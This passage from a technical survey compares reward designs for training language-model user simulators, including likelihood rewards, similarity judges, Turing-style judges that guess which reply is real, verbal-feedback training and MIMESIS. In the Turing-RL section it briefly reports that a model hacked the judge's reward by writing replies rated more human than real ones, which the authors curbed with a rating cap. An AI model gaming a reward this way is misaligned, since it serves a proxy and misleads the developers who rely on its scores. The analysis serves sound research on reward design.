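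For human-like text, wording is part of the target, since a good model of Dana should write "can't" as often as she does. But wording can affect the reward so much that it hides the effect of everything else. At −1.24 per token, a reply of 15 tokens has a log-probability of about −19. Knowing for certain whether an employee will agree, instead of guessing at 60/40, improves this by only 0.67 on average. A baseline removes the part of the reward that all the thoughts for a conversation share, such as the penalty for an odd spelling that none of them could predict. It doesn't remove each thought's chance effects on the probability of the wording, which can easily outweigh its effect on the probability of the decision. A developer who cares mostly about decisions may therefore want a reward that compares meanings.

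Dividing the log-probability by the length of the reply puts long and short replies on the same scale, but it also trains the model to write short replies more often than people do. Suppose half of all people answer a question in 2 tokens and half in 10. The division gives each short reply five times the weight of a long one, so the model that maximises the reward writes the short reply 83 per cent of the time. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the division made little difference to perplexity, but they tested it on datasets with one reference answer per prompt, where it mainly changes how much each prompt counts. Tang and colleagues report that JEPO didn't work well on proofs when they divided by length. JEPO averages the probabilities of the whole reply after several thoughts, and dividing by length first distorts that average.

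The remaining weakness is that the forward KL barely penalises a model that covers people's real replies but garbles one reply in five. REINFORCE can't correct this here, because the program samples only thoughts, not replies. Gandhi and colleagues' annotators found the sampled replies about as natural as real ones, so the problem may be small in short everyday dialogues. Sampling at a lower temperature would remove some of the nonsense, but it would also make common replies too common. To penalise implausible replies during training, the reward has to score replies that the model writes.

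## Judges of similarity and of indistinguishability as rewards

An LLM judge can score a model's reply by comparing it with the reference reply, which a real person wrote. The judge can either rate how close the two replies are in content or try to identify which one the person wrote. Several groups used such judgments to build user simulators in 2026.

### Similarity in what a reply expresses

A person who dislikes a plan might write "not a good start" or "bad idea". Supervised fine-tuning treats these as different targets, so a model can learn a user's favourite words and emojis and still get the user's opinion wrong. *HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards similarity of content. An LLM judge extracts the main points of the generated reply and the real one, then scores how well they match.

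One overall score makes credit assignment hard. If Dana's real reply expresses regret and refuses the shift, a reply that gets only the regret right and one that gets only the refusal right may earn the same reward. HumanLM therefore also trains the model to describe the user's state of mind along six dimensions: beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and manner of communicating. For each batch, the program picks one dimension at random and the model writes several descriptions, such as "empathy toward victims". The judge scores each description from 0 to 1 for consistency with the real reply. It scores the whole group together because, if it scored them separately, it might give full marks to both "direct, without explanation" and a more accurate description that mentions sarcasm. GRPO trains the model on descriptions and full replies together. After training, the model reasons about the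 user's state of mind and then writes the reply.

Nobody asked the users what they felt, so these states are only what a judge can infer from the reply.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-5 mini as the judge and tested it with Claude Haiku 4.5. Their benchmark contains 216,000 responses from 26,000 people, including news comments, book reviews, emails and chats with assistants. The table gives average similarity to the real response on a scale from 0 to 100.

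| Training | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with synthetic thoughts | 8.6 |
| GRPO on the overall similarity score | 10.3 |
| The same, with thinking | 10.4 |
| HumanLM | 13.2 |

The descriptions of states clearly helped, but all the scores are low, and the test measures nearly the same thing as HumanLM's reward. The gain was smallest on chats with assistants, where HumanLM scored 6.08 and GRPO scored 5.83. UserLM, an earlier model fine-tuned to write the user's side of recorded chats, scored 2.47 there.

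A test with people avoids relying on a judge. Each of 111 participants answered a Reddit post and then compared their answer with those of three simulators. Participants judged HumanLM's answer the most similar in 41.4 per cent of cases, compared with 33.3 per cent for an even split. They called its answer "mostly similar" or "nearly identical" to their own in 55.9 per cent of cases, compared with 45.0 per cent for the best alternative. With 111 participants, each of these percentages has a standard error of between 4 and 5 points, so the advantage is plausible but not large.

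### Asking which reply is real

A person could answer the same message in many ways, so a human-like reply can differ from the reference. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* therefore does not require the generated reply to match the reference. Its method is called Turing-RL, after the Turing test. The judge, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, is given the user's earlier messages, the current conversation, and the real and generated replies in random order. It rates which reply the user wrote on a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 means definitely the real reply, 4 means that the judge can't tell, and 7 means definitely the generated reply.

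The judge gives a reply up to one point each for responding to the right part of the conversation, having a goal that suits the user and matching the user's style. It then subtracts penalties for copying, confusing the speakers, attacking claims nobody made and sounding like an assistant. The resulting score determines the rating.

In one example, a user who writes in lower case asked an assistant where rain comes from, and the assistant offered to explain the water cycle. The user's real reply was "is it safe to drink the rain", and the model's was "What is the water cycle?" The real reply got 2.8 points and the model's got 2.0, mostly because of the model's capital letter and question mark. This gap of 0.8 gives a rating of 3.

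The reward for a rating s is

(min(s, 5) − 1)/6.

Ratings are capped at 5 because, in preliminary experiments, the model hacked the reward by learning to write replies that the judge rated as much more human than the real ones. With the cap, ratings of 5, 6 and 7 all earn a reward of 2/3. A tie earns 1/2, so the model still gains by seeming a little more human than the person.

A length penalty applies when a reply is much shorter or longer than the real one. Let r be the reply's length divided by the real one's. In chat, there is no penalty when r is between 0.6 and 1.4. The penalty is 0.4 · (0.6 − r)/0.6 when r is below 0.6 and 0.2 · (r − 1.4)/1.4 when r is above 1.4, up to a maximum of 0.4. A 10-token reply where the person wrote 50 tokens loses about 0.27, which is more than one and a half rating points.

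This penalty can also distort the distribution of lengths. Suppose half of people answer a question in 2 tokens and half in 10, and the conversation doesn't show which it will be. A model that writes each length half the time loses 0.17 on average. A model that always writes 3 tokens loses only 0.11, although nobody writes replies of that length.

### Data and training

The chat data come from PRISM, a collection of conversations between language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. The test set has 880 messages from 128 users who were absent from training. The Reddit data are comments from 14 forums. Two of these forums were kept for testing, with 267 comments from 102 users. The model's input for each user is two to four earlier conversations, or two to six Reddit threads, and a short description of the user that another model wrote from them.

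The simulator is Qwen3-8B. Before reinforcement learning, it was fine-tuned on 3,272 chat messages or 4,264 Reddit comments, each preceded by a thought that explains the real reply without revealing its wording. GRPO training then used 4,174 chat examples or 4,737 Reddit examples from other users, with four sampled replies per example.

The paper starts from the same fine-tuned model each time and compares Turing-RL with two other rewards. Sim-RL uses a similarity score adapted from HumanLM. Logprob-RL uses the likelihood reward of Gandhi and colleagues, averaged over the reply's tokens, but leaves out their supervised term because training was more stable without it.

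### What people and another judge found

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took no part in training, rated all the models on the same scale of 1 to 7. Turing-RL scored highest on both chat and Reddit. GPT-5 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model scored barely higher than the untrained 8-billion-parameter one, because their replies were wordy, cautious and recognisably an assistant's. Sim-RL did not score significantly higher than supervised fine-tuning on this test. Turing-RL matched Sim-RL on similarity to the real reply, even though only Sim-RL was trained on similarity.

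In the human test, 360 people read a user's history and chose which of two replies they thought the user had written. Each figure in the table is the share of 600 choices in which people picked the model's reply, with a 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.49 ± 0.061 | 0.41 ± 0.045 |
| Sim-RL | 0.50 ± 0.055 | 0.52 ± 0.049 |
| Turing-RL | 0.57 ± 0.050 | 0.50 ± 0.051 |

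On chat, Turing-RL beat supervised fine-tuning (p = 0.044) and Sim-RL (p = 0.022). On Reddit, it beat supervised fine-tuning (p = 0.0095) but not Sim-RL (p = 0.61). Only the Reddit result against supervised fine-tuning would remain significant under a strict correction for four tests, which requires p below 0.0125. The human evidence thus supports training with a judge over supervised fine-tuning on Reddit, but only weakly supports the Turing reward over the similarity reward.

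If raters couldn't tell the model's replies from real ones, the win rate would be 0.5. At 0.57, they can tell them apart, but they mistake the difference for a sign that the model's reply is the human one. A rater who picked the reply that seemed less human would be right 57 per cent of the time. A rate of 0.5 doesn't prove success either, because it could come from raters guessing, or from averaging replies that everyone recognises as fake with replies that seem more genuine than the real ones.

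Some of the judgments are probably guesses. On 50 users from each dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the real reply at least as accurately as the majority vote of about six people in every condition except Turing-RL on chat, where accuracy was similar. People found Reddit harder to judge, and the paper treats the human results, especially those for Reddit, as a check on broad trends.

Further results suggest that a model trained with Turing-RL learns the user's manner more than the user's opinions. When the model received only the short description of the user, without the earlier messages, its ratings for human-likeness hardly changed, but its replies were less similar to the real ones. A reply can pass for Dana's because it is short and in lower case, even if Dana would have said the opposite. Training on chat also carried over to conversations about tasks such as booking a ride, where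 the average rating was 3.86 with Turing-RL, 3.65 with Sim-RL and 3.27 with supervised fine-tuning.

### Two studies with opposite conclusions

Gandhi and colleagues found that a judge's reward ruined the replies and that likelihood worked best. In the Turing-RL experiments, however, the likelihood reward did worse than either judge's reward. The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the results.

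| | Gandhi and colleagues | Turing-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
| Judge | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Qwen3.5, 397 billion |
| Question for the judge | How similar are the replies? | Which reply is real? |
| Samples per example | 16 | 4 |
| Training examples | 76,052 | 4,174 (chat), 4,737 (Reddit) |
| Supervised term with likelihood | Kept | Dropped |
| Likelihood model in the human test | Yes | No |

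A weak judge is a likely reason for the collapse in the earlier study, where a small judge rewarded long, overpolite replies. Sim-RL also rewards similarity, yet people chose its replies about half the time. HumanLM's experiments also support this explanation, since GRPO on a similarity score from GPT-5 mini improved similarity even under a different judge. Turing-RL's warm start, length penalty and penalty for sounding like an assistant may also have helped, and no experiment separates these factors.

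The poor result for likelihood is weak evidence about the method that Gandhi and colleagues proposed. Without the supervised term, the model learns which thoughts make the real reply more likely but is not directly trained to write that reply. Tang and colleagues' model also did worse without this term.

The smaller samples probably hurt the likelihood reward too, because it depends on the exact wording of one real reply. With four thoughts instead of 16, the baseline is noisier, and with about 4,000 examples instead of 76,000, the noise averages out over fewer similar conversations.

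Each study's test also favours its preferred reward. Gandhi and colleagues measured the log-probability of real replies, which their reward maximises. Turing-RL's main test uses a different judge from training, but the same question and criteria. Human judges would give a fairer comparison, but the Turing-RL paper left Logprob-RL out of its human test because that method had scored poorly with the LLM judge.

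The two human tests gave similar results for supervised fine-tuning. Annotators chose its replies over real ones 47 per cent of the time in everyday dialogue and 49 per cent of the time in chat, which leaves little room for any reward to improve single short replies. There was more room on Reddit, where both judge-based rewards raised the rate from 41 per cent to about 50 per cent. A direct test would train the complete likelihood method on the Reddit data and include it in the human comparison.

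### A judge that never changes

The Turing judge receives a different real reply each time, but its instructions and parameters stay fixed. Each generated reply therefore has a fixed average score over the replies a person might have written, so the reward does not ensure variety.

Suppose the manager's staff agree to work on Saturday 60 per cent of the time. The judge rates two replies with the same answer as a tie, which scores 4, and otherwise rates the more common answer as slightly more likely to be real. A generated "yes" gets a 4 when the real reply was "yes" and a 5 when it was "no", so it averages 4.4. A generated "no" gets a 3 when the real reply was "yes" and a 4 when it was "no", so it averages 3.4. A model that agreed exactly as often as the staff would average 4, so it would score lower than a model that always said "yes".

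If people made the same judgments in a forced choice and guessed when the answers were the same, the model that always agrees would win 70 per cent of the time. A win rate above one half can therefore result from lost variety. Lost variety may explain the 0.57 on chat, but a tidier style could have the same effect. Lowering the cap to 4 wouldn't solve the problem, because "yes" would still average 4 and "no" 3.4.

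Turing-RL includes a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, but its strength is only 0.001. One rating point is worth 1/6 of a unit of reward. At the optimum, a difference of one point therefore multiplies the ratio between two replies' probabilities by e^(0.167/0.001), or about e¹⁶⁷. GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes this figure, but the penalty is still far too weak to preserve the fine-tuned model's proportions. The short training, about 100 updates over three passes through the data with 128 examples per batch, probably protects variety more than the penalty does.

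A discriminator that keeps training on the model's latest replies would lower the score of "yes" once the model overused it. A developer could also show the judge 20 replies from the model and 20 from people in similar situations, and ask which set people wrote. A set with no refusals would look suspicious, but a single score for 20 replies would bring back the credit assignment problem.

The published tests can't measure how much variety was lost. Turing-RL was tested with one reply per message, sampled at a temperature of 0.6 for chat and 0.4 for Reddit, and such low temperatures reduce variety. HumanLM's similarity scores and human study also assess replies one at a time, so neither set of results shows whether a simulator refuses, complains or changes the subject as often as people do.

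### Criticism in words

A judge that gives a reply 0.4 has usually also worked out what is wrong with it, but GRPO uses only the number. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, use the explanation as well. Their model, Ditto, learns as follows:

1. The model writes a draft reply.
2. A judge scores the draft and explains how to improve it.
3. The model writes a second version with the criticism in its prompt, and this version gets its own score.
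4. GRPO compares all drafts and second versions for the same prompt, and trains the model to write the better ones without seeing the criticism.

If two drafts score 0.4 and their second versions score 0.8, the four scores have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the advantages are −1 for the drafts and +1 for the second versions. A separate GRPO update on the second versions teaches the model to use criticism well.

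Criticism such as "a real customer wouldn't thank the agent here" can lead the model to write a reply that it would otherwise never sample. This requires generating twice as many replies and introduces some bias, because the second versions come from a prompt that includes the criticism, while the update treats them as though they came from the prompt without it.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on ten tasks, including role play, predicting mistakes in school mathematics and simulating users. The average score was 0.533 before training, 0.678 with plain GRPO and 0.726 with Ditto. On the two tasks that simulate users, Ditto scored 0.713 and 0.930, compared with 0.683 and 0.863 for GRPO. Ditto did slightly worse than GRPO on literary role play and on predicting mathematics mistakes. Plain GRPO also made the model worse at keeping secrets in simulated social situations, and Ditto reduced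 this decline.

Verbal criticism from a fixed judge helps the model find high-scoring replies, but it doesn't change which replies score highest. The model may therefore reach those replies sooner than it would without the criticism.

### Training for difficult behaviour

Simulators also serve as practice partners for assistants, where a lack of variety has practical consequences. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an assistant based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6 per cent of the tasks in a service benchmark when real people played the customer, and 82.4 to 84.4 per cent when leading general-purpose models did. The paper attributes the gap to simulated customers that are too cooperative and explicit.

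MIMESIS is a simulator with 4 or 9 billion parameters. It learned first from 21.2 million examples of human messages, then from 2,155 conversations in which users reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the assistant's answers. These reports are better evidence of a user's state of mind than what HumanLM's judge infers from replies.

Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.6 to find 13 kinds of difficult behaviour in these conversations, such as adding requirements late, ignoring a clarifying question or judging answers by a standard the user never mentioned. Reinforcement learning then trained the simulator on 23 existing simulation tasks and on customer-service calls in which it had to display an assigned behaviour. For these calls, the reward is

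(2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c)/5,

where a judge scores whether the behaviour occurs (e), whether it comes at a suitable point (p), whether it seems natural (n) and whether it fits the facts of the case (c). The reward is halved if the simulator describes the behaviour instead of acting it out.

Assigning behaviours is a direct way to prevent collapse onto one kind of customer, because a model that always cooperates fails most of these calls. But it doesn't ensure that difficult behaviours are as common as they are among humans. Two thirds of the calls had an assigned difficult behaviour, while GPT-5.6 found 862 instances of such behaviour in the 2,155 recorded conversations, so at most 40 per cent of those conversations contained one. Customers on service calls may be more difficult than users of a chatbot, but Phan and colleagues did not set the training proportions to match either group.

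On a test that compares simulated conversations with 600 real ones, MIMESIS-9B matched the human reference in 94.0 per cent of judgments about traits such as style, pacing and the flow of information. Claude Opus 5 reached 80.6 per cent and Ditto 71.3 per cent. HumanLM reached 28.4 per cent, below the 44.4 per cent of Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from. HumanLM's training rewarded the content of single replies, and this result suggests that such a reward can make whole conversations less realistic.

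The service benchmark comes closer to testing a distribution, because it compares totals over many conversations. Communication style covers features such as politeness, length and stylistic variation, and a higher score is better. Outcome error is the gap between the assistant's success rates with simulated users and with real users, averaged over levels of difficulty, and a lower error is better. Osim-8B is a simulator from another group.

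| Simulator | Communication style | Outcome error |
|---|---|---|
| MIMESIS-9B | 51.8 | 0.069 |
| Osim-8B | 62.1 | 0.135 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 | 0.188 |
| Qwen3-8B, no simulator training | 58.7 | 0.469 |
| Agreement between people | 87.4 | 0.081 |

MIMESIS makes tasks about as hard as real users do, but it matches their style no better than an untrained model. On another benchmark, a judge could also still tell its conversations from human ones. The judge's accuracy was 38.7 points away from chance with MIMESIS, compared with 42.3 points with Claude Opus 5. If the judge did better than chance, it was right about 89 per cent of the time with MIMESIS. A judge can therefore recognise a simulator much more easily from whole conversations than from the single replies in the Turing-RL test.

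### Do assistants improve?

Phan and colleagues trained an assistant in simulated conversations with either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS as the user, then tested it in eight environments with nine other simulators. The average score was 26.10 after training with GPT-5.5 and 29.54 after training with MIMESIS. Training with MIMESIS led to better results with all nine test simulators.

An extra training signal raised the average to 31.09. After each conversation, another model reads the simulator's private thoughts and next message and writes a short note on how the assistant could have answered better. Training then gives more weight to the tokens of the original answer that become more likely when the note is in the prompt.

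The gains may come from the simulator's difficulty rather than its realism. An assistant that practises with customers who withhold information learns to ask for it, and it might learn the same from a crude simulator that was merely uncooperative. The experiment doesn't include a comparison with such a simulator. All nine test users were also language models, including HumanLM and Ditto, so the results show that the assistant can cope with unfamiliar simulators, but whether it would serve people better is untested.
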